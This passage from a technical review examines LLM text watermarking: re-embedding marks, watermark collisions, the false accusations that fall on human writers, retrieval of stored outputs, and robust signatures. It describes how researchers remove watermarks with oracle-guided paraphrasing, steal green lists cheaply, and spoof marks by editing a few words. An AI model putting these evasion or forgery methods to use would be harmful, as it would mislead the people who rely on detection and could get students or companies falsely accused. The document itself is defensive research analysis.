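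Code was much harder to watermark than prose. The researchers rephrased short programs from two standard collections, which average 80 and 180 tokens, then ran each program's tests. The table shows the share of programs that still worked and the share of those that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Raising the temperature makes the model's choices more random.

| Llama model | Working, temperature 1.0 | Detected | Working, temperature 1.4 | Detected |
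|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3B | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8B | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 70B | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The 8B model gives the best compromise, but even at the higher temperature it breaks 29% of the programs, and the detector misses most of the rest. Re-embedding is therefore of little use for short pieces of code, and their length is part of the reason.

### One watermark on top of another

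An attacked text may still contain part of its old watermark when the new one is embedded. Researchers call this overlap a watermark collision and have mostly studied it as a threat. *REMARK-LLM* tested re-watermarking as a removal attack in 2023, before it was proposed as a defence.

In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to both watermarks. LLaMA-2-13B wrote watermarked texts of up to 128 tokens, then paraphrased them under a second watermark. Weak watermarks used a boost of 2, and strong ones used 5. The table shows the results for texts that started with a weak KGW watermark, at a false positive rate of 1%.

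| Paraphrase | Old watermark detected | New watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – |
| Without a watermark | 71.7% | – |
| Weak KGW, different key | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Weak Unigram | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Weak SIR | 3.4% | 90.1% |
| Strong KGW, different key | 4.1% | 97.4% |
| Strong Unigram | 6.2% | 99.9% |
| Strong SIR | 0.2% | 92.8% |

A strong new watermark can almost always be embedded, even in text that already has one, which favours re-embedding. But it also erases the old watermark in nearly every text. Paraphrasing without a watermark left the old one detectable in 72% of texts, while paraphrasing with a strong KGW watermark left it detectable in only 4%. This is partly because the second key steers the model towards words that the first key did not favour.

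A checker that re-embeds under a different key therefore destroys evidence about where the text came from. It should run the detector on the text as received and keep that result. Using the original key would not solve the problem, because the old and new evidence would combine into one score, and nobody could tell how much of it was there before the rewrite.

Strong watermarks can also reduce quality. Luo and colleagues conclude that most collisions caused no significant decline in quality, which they judged by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. But paraphrases of texts with a weak KGW watermark had a perplexity of 6.96 when the paraphraser added no watermark and 15.67 when it added a strong KGW watermark. With a strong Unigram watermark, perplexity fell to 5.05, but low perplexity isn't always good, since repetitive text is also easy to predict.

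Luo and colleagues suggest that collisions could reveal an existing watermark without its key. A weak KGW watermark seems easy to add to plain text but hard to add to marked text, so if adding it fails, the text probably already has a watermark. A selective checker could use this to spot residual signals from other companies' models. But the evidence is thin. The 99.9% success rate they quote for plain text matches the rate for text the model wrote freely, while the rates of about 20–28% for marked text come from paraphrases. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning, which leaves fewer word choices to mark. A fair comparison would add the same weak watermark while paraphrasing unmarked text.

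Re-embedding can also change which company appears responsible for a text. If Claude rewrites an answer from ChatGPT, the result carries Anthropic's watermark and may lose OpenAI's. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests giving each watermark its own part of a document, such as the title, the abstract or the main text. That might work for companies cooperating on one document, but when someone pastes an essay into a second chatbot and it rewrites the text, the new watermark covers the whole essay.

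A checker can also try to repair the original watermark instead of embedding a new one. *AliMark* (2026) describes a watermark that assigns a bit to each sentence, so a paraphrase that splits or merges sentences misaligns the sequence. The detector tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in half, then looks for the version that best fits the key. A text of 20 sentences gives about 40 versions to test. Testing more versions raises the chance of an accidental match, so the threshold has to allow for this. The procedure adds no new evidence to the text, so it can help only if some of the original watermark has survived.

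### Tests of the defence

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of re-embedding against an oracle-based attack. Such a test would attack watermarked texts, re-embed the watermark and measure how often the detector flags the results. It would also have to apply the same re-embedding step to human-written texts and report how often the detector flags those.

*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, in which a cooperating model re-marks a text as it passes through. The practical obstacle is that models split text into tokens differently, and most detectors only work with the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text. When Wang and Li used other tokenizers, detection of KGW fell from 99.6% to below 2%. If one company's model rewrites text from another's, a detector built for the original model will therefore miss the new mark, even if both companies use the same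 scheme and key.

ByteMark avoids this by placing the signal in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each byte gets a pseudorandom score between 0 and 1, which depends on the key and up to eight preceding bytes. At each step, the program averages the byte scores within every candidate token and boosts the quarter of tokens with the highest averages. The detector needs only the text and the key. If it finds m distinct combinations of a byte and its context, with an average score of ū, the z-score is

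z = √(12m) · (ū − 1/2)

Any model can apply this rule, so several companies could share one watermark. With the rule applied, a 3-billion-parameter model generated text at 97% of its normal speed, compared with 3% for SemStamp, which has to write and discard many sentences. The weak point is the shared key, because a leak would expose every participant's watermark.

To test re-embedding, Wang and Li took watermarked passages of about 200 tokens from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and had three other models rewrite them. The table gives the AUC with and without re-embedding.

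| Rewriting model | Without re-embedding | With re-embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| DIPPER | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.835 | 0.989 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the figures for Mistral imply that re-embedding would raise the share of texts a detector catches from about 17% to about 82%, at a false positive rate of 1%. This is encouraging for a group of companies that want a watermark to survive translation and editing by one another's models.

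Wang and Li's experiment has two gaps as a test of the defence against removal. First, each rewriter made a single pass, with no quality oracle and no long series of accepted changes. This may not matter much for the detection rate, since a new watermark doesn't depend on what is left of the old one. The second gap is more important: all the texts were machine-written before they were rewritten. Wang and Li compared them with human writing that no model had rewritten, where the false positive rate was about 2% at a threshold of z = 2, close to what theory predicts. They do not report how often the detector flags human writing after a participating model has rewritten it. They note that the result concerns the newly embedded signal, not the survival of the original one.

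In one of the experiments with Dickens, Llama rephrased the scene from *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge tells Marley's ghost that it may be an undigested bit of beef. The new version had a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which would pass a detection threshold of z = 4. The watermark was real, because a language model had just chosen the words, but the scene dates from 1843. A high detection rate after re-embedding is evidence that the model can watermark a text, but not of who wrote the original.

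## Can re-embedding tell machine text from human text?

The watermarked scene from *A Christmas Carol* illustrates the main objection to using re-embedding to test a text's origin. A watermarking model leaves its pattern in whatever it rewrites, whether human writing or attacked machine text. Finding the watermark afterwards therefore shows only that the re-embedding worked.

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) reported the Dickens experiments in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* and also rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs in four languages. At their highest temperature setting, the median p-value for rewritten texts of 400 to 600 tokens was about 7 × 10⁻⁹ in English and below 10⁻¹⁹ in Spanish, French and Russian. At a more moderate temperature, the English median was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which would not meet a threshold of z = 4.

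The detector was working correctly. Fernandez and colleagues had tried 50 candidate keys for each setup, kept the one that behaved best on unmarked text, and confirmed its false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. But that rate applies only to text written without the key. A re-embedding model uses the key to choose its words, so the rate no longer applies to the rewritten text, whether a human or a machine wrote the original.

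For images, Google accordingly says in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that a detected SynthID mark means its AI "created or edited" all or part of the file. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector labelled as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. Whatever caused those labels, a mark that covers both making and editing cannot show which one happened.

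### Re-embedding and detection as a single test

A more general argument covers every checker that has no prior information about where a text came from. It appears to be unpublished, but it follows from the definitions behind the impossibility theorem and a standard result in statistics.

Suppose a checker receives a text y. A model rewrites y using the key k and random numbers r, and the detector tests the result. Together, the two stages take a text and a key and return a yes or no, so they are themselves a detector. Zhang and colleagues define a detector as deterministic, whereas a rewriting model picks its words at random, but the checker can satisfy the definition by drawing r in advance and storing it as part of the key.

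The impossibility theorem then covers the combined test wherever its assumptions hold. Its false positive rate, ε_pos, must be measured for the whole procedure, on texts as they arrive. A checker that re-embeds everything has an ε_pos close to 1, so it flags almost every text, whether or not it comes from an attacker. If the checker keeps ε_pos at 1%, an attacker whose random walk has fully mixed will evade it about 99% of the time, as with any other detector.

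Real walks don't mix fully, so a trace of the watermark often survives, and the theorem then guarantees less. But the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests, still limits what a checker can detect, because it identifies the test that detects the most at any chosen false positive rate. That test divides the probability that an attack on a machine text would produce exactly these words by the probability that a human author would write them, and flags the texts with the highest ratios. Re-embedding cannot improve on this test, because the rewriting model works from the same text and key, and its random numbers contain no information about who wrote the original.

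Nobody can calculate the ideal test for real prose, because that would require the probability of every possible human essay. The usual test, which counts green tokens, is not ideal, so re-embedding might still beat it. Any improvement would have to come from evidence that was in the text before re-embedding.

### An example with 10,000 essays

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 8,000 are human-written and 2,000 are machine-written and have been through an oracle-based attack. Assume that z-scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the human essays and on 1.63 for the attacked ones, the average that Zhang and colleagues reported for KGW. Assume also that re-embedding always works, so the detector finds a watermark in every re-embedded essay. The table shows what happens if the university re-embeds only the essays above a given starting score.

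| Essays re-embedded | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Human share of flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| z above 1 | 1,471 | 1,269 | 46% |
| z above 2 | 711 | 182 | 20% |
| z above 3 | 171 | 11 | 6% |
| z above 4 | 18 | fewer than 1 | 1% |

Re-embedding the watermark in every essay flags all 10,000, so the university learns nothing. Re-embedding it only in essays that score above z = 2 flags about 710 machine essays and 182 human ones, whereas the ordinary detector, with its threshold of 4, would catch only 18 machine essays. The whole improvement comes from the lower threshold, since flagging every essay above 2 would give the same result without rewriting anything.

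Under these assumptions, no test based on the z-score does better than a simple threshold, because the likelihood ratio, e^(1.63z − 1.33), always increases with z.

The share of flagged essays written by people also depends on how common cheating is. If only 500 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, the same threshold would flag about 178 machine essays and 216 human ones, so most of the accused students would be innocent.

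Re-embedding can also make weak evidence look strong. A human essay has about a 1 in 44 chance of scoring above 2. If one does, re-embedding might raise its score to 7, which an untouched text would reach by chance about once in a trillion times. A disciplinary panel that saw only the second score would treat a fairly ordinary coincidence as near-certain proof that a machine wrote the essay.

Unlike re-embedding, testing more text would help tell machine text from human text. If a student submitted six attacked essays with independent z-scores around 1.63, their combined z-score would average about 4 (1.63 × √6). The checker would have to test the essays as received, because re-embedding would mask what remains of the original watermark.

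### Could the effort of restoring a watermark reveal more?

A defender of the proposal could reply that the checker should count the changes needed to re-embed the watermark. An attacked machine text still has part of its old watermark, so it should need fewer changes than a human text.

If effort is measured by counting changes, the effort needed to re-embed the watermark is equivalent to the z-score. For a 200-token text, with a fixed green list containing half the vocabulary and a threshold of 129 green tokens, an average attacked text at z = 1.63 has about 111.5 green tokens and needs 17 or 18 more. An average human text has 100 and needs 29. The effort is always 129 minus the number of green tokens, so it ranks texts in the same order as z.

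The idea is more promising if effort also reflects how natural each change would be. A red word is strong evidence against the watermark if a watermarking model would almost certainly have picked a green synonym there, but weak evidence if it belongs to a fixed phrase. The usual count gives both words the same weight. Fernandez and colleagues tried a simple version of this, ignoring tokens where the model had little choice, and detection improved only marginally. They did not try it on attacked text, where it might matter more.

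Statisticians have found larger gains with edited text. The usual test adds up a score for every token, so after heavy editing the many tokens without a signal can mask the few that still have one. A goodness-of-fit test compares the distribution of token scores with the one expected in unmarked text, and can detect a small excess of very high scores even if the total barely changes.

*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) compares the best possible test for the Gumbel-max watermark in long texts with tests that add up scores. If a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens still carries the watermark, and the model picks something other than its most likely token with a probability of about n^(−q), the best test works when q + 2p is below 1, but tests that add up scores need q + p to be below 1/2. For a text of 10,000 tokens where the model picks a less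 likely token one time in ten, q is 1/4. Ignoring constants, the best test then needs about 3% of the tokens to still carry the watermark, and tests that add up scores need 10%. When the model has many plausible choices for every token, q is close to 0 and both kinds of test need about 1%.

In practice, the advantage depends on the kind of edit. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that goodness-of-fit tests consistently did better when an editor removed the tokens with the highest scores, but no single test was best against ordinary edits. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) examines OpenAI's scheme and shows that, for a fixed share of edited text, the sum's chance of missing the watermark falls with length at less than the best possible rate. A scan that looks for the surplus at several scales reaches that rate without knowing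 how much of the text was edited. The proof does not yet cover the way OpenAI's software handles repeated phrases.

So the reply is correct that the usual count wastes evidence. But each of these tests runs directly on the text as received, which controls the false positive rate and avoids the computation needed for a rewrite.

### Measuring how much a rewrite changes the text

Another possible measure of effort, which doesn't depend on the watermark, is how much a text changes when a model rewrites it. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) proves, under a simplified model of how machines write, that human text changes more on average. Machine text is already close to the phrasing a model is likely to produce, so the rewrite changes less. This measure might work even after a perfect removal attack, since the replacement phrases come from another language model.

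The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only detectors whose false positives depend on a random key. A keyed detector is unlikely to flag any particular human essay, because the key is drawn at random. A style-based detector has no random key, so it will always flag a human essay that reads like machine text. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction and cite evidence that several style-based detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

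*Learning to Rewrite* (2024) measures similarity as one minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text, and finds that the score separating human from machine writing often shifts from one subject area to another. A school that applies a threshold set on news articles to essays may therefore accuse the wrong people. The test also needs no secret key, so an attacker can easily counter it by running it as one more condition in the quality oracle.

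If a checker combines this idea with a watermark, re-embedding could mark human essays more strongly than machine ones. A model that changes human writing more than machine writing probably makes more free choices while rewriting it, and those choices are where a watermark goes. Nobody appears to have measured this.

### Text whose origin is already known

The strongest reply is to use re-embedding only to preserve an already established label, not to discover a text's origin. If a company translates its own chatbot's answers and then re-embeds the watermark, the label is correct. The false-positive objection doesn't apply in this case because no human text enters the process.

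Human text can still end up watermarked if platforms rely on a detector to decide where a text came from. Suppose each platform that translates or edits a text re-marks it only if the detector finds a watermark on arrival, with a false positive rate of 1%. Each rewrite changes the wording and so creates a new chance of a false match. A human-written text that passes through ten platforms has about a 10% chance of picking up a watermark along the way, and every later platform will then renew it. Because this error persists instead of affecting a single test, a platform that re-marks text needs a much stricter threshold than one that only reports a result. At a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the chance over ten platforms falls to about 0.03%.

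### Before circulation or at the checker

Re-embedding is hard to time if it is meant to stop deliberate removal. A company can restore the watermark before a text circulates, while it still knows the origin, but an attacker can then remove it again the same way. *DualGuard* (2025) points out that once a text is out, the company that marked it can neither control nor see what happens to it. An attacker only has to do the last rewrite on a private computer before submitting the text.

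Re-embedding the watermark just before the test can't show whether a machine wrote the text, because the checker adds the watermark without knowing the text's origin. The checker acts after the attacker's last rewrite, so nobody can remove the watermark again before the test, but human text put through the same process would carry it too. Acting last therefore gives the defender little advantage.

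Having more platforms re-mark text does not remove the dilemma, but it forces an attacker to remove the watermark again whenever the text passes through one of them. That could matter to someone who spreads articles through several large platforms, but it does not affect a student who submits an essay directly to a university.

### Spoofing and false attribution

The false positives discussed so far are accidental, but a spoofer causes them on purpose, perhaps to make a racist pamphlet appear to come from a particular company's model. *RLSpoofer* (2026) sorts existing spoofing methods into three groups: making small edits to watermarked text, querying the detector repeatedly to build a text that passes, and learning the watermark's pattern from a collection of marked output.

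Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, show that an outsider can learn a watermark's pattern cheaply. Their method compares how often words follow one another in marked and ordinary text, which gives a rough picture of the secret green lists. A second model then favours the words that seem green. The queries cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices, and the spoofed texts passed the detector as watermarked more than 80% of the time. They report similar results from paraphrasing existing unmarked texts with the stolen pattern, which in effect re-embeds the watermark without the key.

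The same knowledge helps with removal, since the second model can avoid green words instead. On long texts, this raised the success rate of a standard paraphraser from almost 0% to over 80%. Later work has made stealing the watermark easier. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) reports a method that matches an earlier one's results using 2,000 marked texts instead of 10,000. *DITTO* (2025) trains another model on the marked output until it reproduces the watermark by itself.

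A longer context can make this kind of spoofing harder, but it also makes the watermark easier to erase. In *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) found that after ChatGPT rewrote the text, detection at a false positive rate of 1% was 73.5% with a context of four tokens and 32.4% with a context of 32. Their design, SEEK, lets several tokens in the context independently recover the same part of the green list, so an editor has to change all of them. It resisted both removal and spoofing better than the comparable older scheme.

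An open re-embedding service would make all this effort unnecessary, because anyone could paste in a threatening letter, a forged statement or a rival's article and receive a version marked with the genuine key. A design like SEEK would not prevent this, because the user never has to learn the pattern. A student whose essay did come from a chatbot could also claim that the service had added the watermark, and nobody could tell from the watermark alone whether this was true.

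Chatbots that watermark their translations and rewrites already offer something similar, but a re-embedding service would try to keep the text as close as possible to the original and would present the watermark as evidence of where the text came from. According to *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a positive result supports a claim about origin only if the key stays within the generation process that the company has declared and the author did not build the text with the detector's help. A public service that uses the key on other people's writing breaks the first condition, however accurate the detector is. *VOW*'s test wrongly flagged only six of a million unmarked texts, but it would correctly find the watermark in every text where the service had successfully embedded it.

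Restricting what the service accepts does not solve the problem. *WaterVIB* (2026), which concerns images, proposes refusing any image that already has a watermark, so that nobody can overwrite it. Applied to text, that rule would let through all human writing and every machine text whose watermark an attacker had removed. The opposite rule, to re-embed only where some watermark remains, would keep out most human writing. But if the service were open to the public, an attacker could keep editing a text until the service refused it, and would then know that the service had found no trace of the watermark.

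Rewriting can also transfer credit or blame between companies. *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020), which introduced an early neural watermark for text, reports that adding a second watermark weakened the first, and that the second could be read with about 96% accuracy. The paper argues that an attacker gains little because traces of the first watermark would expose the second, but this defence fails if the first disappears. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), a second watermark reliably suppressed the first in images under all eight methods tested, and left a new message that the attacker could use to claim ownership.

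Small edits to genuinely watermarked text pose a different problem, known as piggyback spoofing. A watermark that survives more edits lets someone add more false content under the company's name. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each marked text so that it became false or meant the opposite. About 94% of the results still scored above z = 4. The researchers read a sample of 100 and judged 92 to be both fluent and wrong. For example, a biography of Alan Turing kept its score of 5.98 after edits that made him an American born in 1950.

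Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, respond by embedding two watermarks at once, a sturdy one that survives edits and a fragile one that breaks easily. If only the sturdy one remains, the detector flags the text as tampered with. Re-embedding could undo this protection. If a platform received the false biography, found the sturdy watermark and renewed both, the tampered text would then test as intact. To prevent this, the platform would have to check the fragile watermark first and refuse to renew it on any text that failed, including the many texts edited for honest reasons.

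## What stored records and regenerated references can add

A detector that has only the key and the attacked text cannot recover evidence that the attack destroyed, and re-embedding the watermark does not restore it. A provider that keeps a copy of everything its model generates can also compare the text with that copy, which the attacker cannot edit.

### Searching a provider's own outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes detecting a model's text by retrieval and introduces the paraphrasing model DIPPER. The provider stores every answer its model gives. When a teacher submits an essay, a program measures how similar it is to each stored answer and reports a match if the highest score exceeds a threshold. The method works without a watermark because it doesn't depend on how the model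 chose its words.

Krishna and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. One compares embeddings, so texts with similar meanings score highly. The other uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The table shows how often each method, at a 1% false positive rate, detected 300-token answers after DIPPER had heavily reworded and reordered them. The database held 9,000 answers from three language models.

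| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
| Search by meaning | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| Search by shared words | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

BM25, which searches for shared words, did best, although the argument for retrieval is that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. This is probably because a paraphraser also has to keep names and technical terms, which are the rare words that BM25 weights most heavily. An attacker who is free to change the facts can replace those words too.

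The largest test used 15 million stored outputs from T5-XXL, an open model from Google. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found the source of 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With one million stored outputs, the rates were 98.3% and 90.0%. In a database of two million outputs, the search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and the detection rate rose with length until it levelled off at about 50 tokens.

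Detection falls as the database grows because every stored text is another chance of a false match. If an unrelated text matches a given entry with probability q, the false positive rate for N independent entries is about Nq. Keeping that rate at 1% with 15 million entries requires a q of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With two billion entries, roughly the number of monthly visits to ChatGPT in 2023, q has to be 5 × 10⁻¹². A watermark doesn't have this problem, since its false positive rate doesn't depend on how much text the model has written. As a crude extrapolation, if the detection rate on Wikipedia kept falling by the same amount each time the database grew by the same factor, it would be about 63% at two billion entries. A teacher could avoid much of this loss by searching only texts stored between setting the essay and collecting it.

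Evidence at that scale is hard to find. Krishna and colleagues estimated that collecting a billion ChatGPT answers would cost an outsider about $1 million, so only a provider could easily run the test. Some later academic work uses far less data. *ExaGPT* (2025) looks up each span of a text in a collection of human and machine examples, but the collection has only 2,000 pairs of texts and is not a provider's log.

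Another design combines a record with a watermark. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes WaterPool, which stores an embedding of each output with the private key used for it. The detector finds the closest embedding, takes its key and runs the watermark test. Wrongly matching human text to a record is unlikely to cause a false positive, because the text is unlikely to contain the pattern for the retrieved key. But an attack that removes the watermark still defeats this design, because the test depends on it.

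### What a record can show after a random walk

Records would not help against the attacker in the impossibility theorem, because after complete mixing the final text is independent of both the original and the key. Suppose the walk ends within a distance ε of its stationary distribution, and a fresh text from that distribution matches the stored original with probability α. The attacked text then matches with probability at most α + ε. If ε is 0, a search may still find the record, because both texts answer the same prompt, but it would be just as likely to do so for a fresh text from the stationary distribution, which has no connection to the original.

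Retrieval can help because real attacks stop far short of erasing every trace of the source text, as the tracing test in *Sandcastles in the Storm* showed. In that test, however, the judge chose between two known starting texts, one of which was always the source. A university searching millions of records has a much harder task.

Even a very accurate judge can fail when there are many candidates. With no errors left in 4,555 tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,500, assuming the tests were independent. If 1,000 other students had asked the same chatbot for an essay on the same question, a judge with that error rate would on average prefer 0.7 of their essays to the true source. The university also has to decide whether the source is among the stored texts at all, and the tracing test gives no false positive rate for that decision.

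Krishna and colleagues also paraphrased each text only once, which is a milder attack than a long random walk. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that five rounds of paraphrasing already reduce the accuracy of retrieval considerably. The order of topics and arguments survives a walk best, but a search for shared words largely ignores it. A checker could use a fast search to make a shortlist and then have a language model compare the outlines, but this works only if the shortlist includes the source.

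Stored records also make it harder for an attacker to test drafts. Anyone with a copy of a style-based detector can run it privately, but checking a draft against stored records requires querying the provider, which alone has the database. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers limit the number of queries and watch for users who submit a series of slightly altered texts.

The quality oracle can also expose the attacker. If a student asks the watermarked model to grade every version, as in Barak's example, and the provider logs prompts as well as answers, the log will contain all the drafts, including the final one. To avoid this, the attacker has to run both oracles on a private computer, which may mean using a weaker judge.

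### Regenerating the answer instead of storing it

A provider could store only the prompt and the random seed, then regenerate the answer when somebody submits a suspect text. A model's answer depends on its weights and settings, the prompt, and the random numbers used for sampling. If all these are the same, the model should produce the same answer, and the checker can compare it with the suspect text, as in retrieval.

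At best, a regenerated answer is identical to the one the provider could have stored, so it adds no evidence. Regenerating answers instead of storing them saves little space, because text takes up very little. The provider would also have to keep every old model working. Tiny rounding differences between computers can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Searching by regenerating answers would be slow. Krishna and colleagues put ChatGPT's response time at about ten seconds, so regenerating two billion answers one after another would take more than 600 years. They estimate that a laptop could search the same number of stored texts in 130 seconds. A checker who relied on regeneration would therefore need to know which few prompts to try.

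Nobody seems to have published a test of this idea on text whose prompt and seed were stored. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) lists related methods, including detectors that compare a text with a continued or rewritten version of it, and one that infers the likely prompt. These test for machine writing in general, whereas a stored seed would identify one particular answer.

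*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses the prompt without regenerating anything. A model measures how surprising each token is, and the test checks whether the average is close to the value expected if the suspected model wrote the text. The paper proves how far this average can stray by chance at a given length, which limits false accusations. But the expected value applies to text the suspected model wrote, and after a long random walk most of the words come from another model.

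### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, put a compressed record into the text itself, so nobody has to keep a database. Their scheme builds on digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits computed from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An ordinary signature fails if a single bit of the message changes, so it is useless for text that people edit. A robust signature stays valid if the message is close to the one signed.

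The scheme offers two guarantees beyond ordinary detection:

- **Unforgeability:** An attacker with limited computing power can query the watermarked model as often as they like, but cannot produce a text that tests as watermarked unless it is close to one of the model's responses.
- **Recoverability:** If a text is close to one of the model's responses, the detector can reconstruct the original wording of nearly the whole passage, without a database, the prompt or the model.

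The program divides the text into blocks of n bits. It computes a short fingerprint of each block, signs the fingerprint and hides both in the model's word choices in the next block. The detector reads them back, checks the signature and tests whether the fingerprint matches the previous block. No block follows the last one to hold its fingerprint and signature, so the detector cannot recover them.

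A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how a fingerprint can restore a text. The seven bits 0110010 have ones at positions 2, 3 and 6, which are 010, 011 and 110 in binary. Adding these without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, gives the fingerprint 111, or 7. If somebody changes the fifth bit to a one, the same sum gives 010, or 2. Adding 7 and 2 in the same way gives 101, or 5, the position of the changed bit. Three bits of fingerprint are enough to repair any single change among seven bits. The fingerprints in the scheme can repair many changes, but they are much longer.

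The guarantees hold only if an attacker's changes stay within strict limits. When the detection key is secret, the changes must be substitutions, and at least two consecutive blocks must each have no more than a fixed share of their bits changed. That share is always below a quarter. When the key is public, the permitted share is far smaller, on the order of 1/(ℓ log n), where ℓ is the number of bits the model needs to produce an unpredictable passage. The first ℓ bits of every block must also remain unchanged.

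Blocks also have to be long, because the proof assumes that the signature and hash together take up a negligible share of each block. A common signature has 512 bits and a common hash 256. If negligible means a tenth, a block has 7,680 bits, or 480 tokens at 16 bits each. An inserted word shifts everything after it in the same block, so the guarantee no longer covers a text with one insertion in every second block. An oracle-based attack makes far more changes than that. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of distance may miss many removal attacks, and they expect a version that tolerates insertions and deletions to be achievable.

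Ordinary prose may not even be random enough for the secret-key version. The program cannot always write the bit it needs when the model strongly prefers the other one, and these errors count towards the same limit of a quarter. Under the paper's embedding rule, the less likely value of each bit must therefore have an average probability above 25% before an attacker changes anything. This requires at least half a bit of entropy per bit of text, or eight bits per token, which is as much as choosing among 256 equally likely tokens at every step. The entropy condition printed in the paper requires more than 2n bits of entropy in a block of n bits, which is impossible, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

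The scheme is more promising against false attribution than against removal. For the altered Turing biography, a detector that could recover the original would show the reader which facts had changed. But unforgeability has a gap, because everything the model writes counts as a genuine response. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a racist pamphlet word for word and it complies, the copy has a valid signature.

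### A robust mark and a fragile one

The paired watermarks of Feng and colleagues detect tampering but do not restore the original text. The robust mark depends on one preceding token, so an edit damages only a small part of it. The fragile mark depends on everything written so far, so a visible change spoils it from that point on. If the robust mark is missing, the detector reports no watermark.

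This scheme has no proven distance bound, only measured results. Feng and colleagues tested it on texts from two small open models, replacing 5–10% of the tokens at random or having another model reverse the text's sentiment. With 1% of intact texts wrongly flagged, the detector recognised 89.5–100% of the altered texts as tampered with. Checking for a drop in an ordinary watermark's single score caught at most 23.1%. After paraphrasing, the robust mark was still detectable in 79–92% of texts.

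The provider can strengthen one mark at the expense of the other. For one model and dataset, increasing the robust mark's weight from equal to four times that of the fragile mark raised detection after paraphrasing from 82.0% to 92.4%. Detection of reversed sentiment fell from 99.4% to 97.2%.

How much an edit lowers the fragile score depends on where it falls in the text. A change halfway through leaves about half of the score, but a change in the last sentence barely affects it. Somebody could therefore reverse the conclusion of a medical summary, and the summary would still test as intact. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the end of the text separately, but have not tested this.

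They also found that the signature in Bileve, an earlier scheme, failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts. Bileve signs the numbers that stand for a model's tokens, but the detector has to split the text into tokens again and often got different ones. Lin and colleagues' scheme also works on tokens, so it may have the same problem. The paired marks avoid it by using the visible text, after the program has standardised spaces and lookalike letters.

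The fragile mark adds nothing against an oracle-based attack, because the detector can report tampering only while the robust mark survives, and in that case an ordinary watermark detector would also flag the text.

### The costs of keeping records

Storage space is the smallest problem with keeping records of generated text. Krishna and colleagues assumed two billion ChatGPT sessions a month with 500 tokens each, which is a trillion tokens, or about 5 terabytes, a month. Even with a hundred times as much text, a year of records would take 6,000 terabytes, while Google's search index takes more than 100,000.

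Privacy is a more serious concern, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. Even a service that answers only yes or no reveals something about the database. Someone who suspects a colleague of writing a complaint with a chatbot could submit a guess at its wording and see whether it matches. Krishna and colleagues propose admitting only trusted users such as teachers, limiting queries and removing private details from the records. WaterPool stores embeddings instead of full texts, which exposes less but requires searching by meaning, the weaker method in Krishna and colleagues' tests.

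Another difficulty is that European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, which a student could use to remove the evidence before handing in an essay. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection is a good enough reason to postpone erasure, perhaps under the law's exception for legal claims. In 2023 OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days, even for users who had opted out of storing their history. A month would cover many school assignments but not a dissertation that takes a year.

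Searching stored records can also lead to false accusations. Models sometimes reproduce famous texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and a search would then attribute these texts to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data. If a student had a chatbot proofread an essay, the provider's records would contain a near copy of it. If the provider also kept the prompt, it would show that the student's version came first, which a watermark cannot do.

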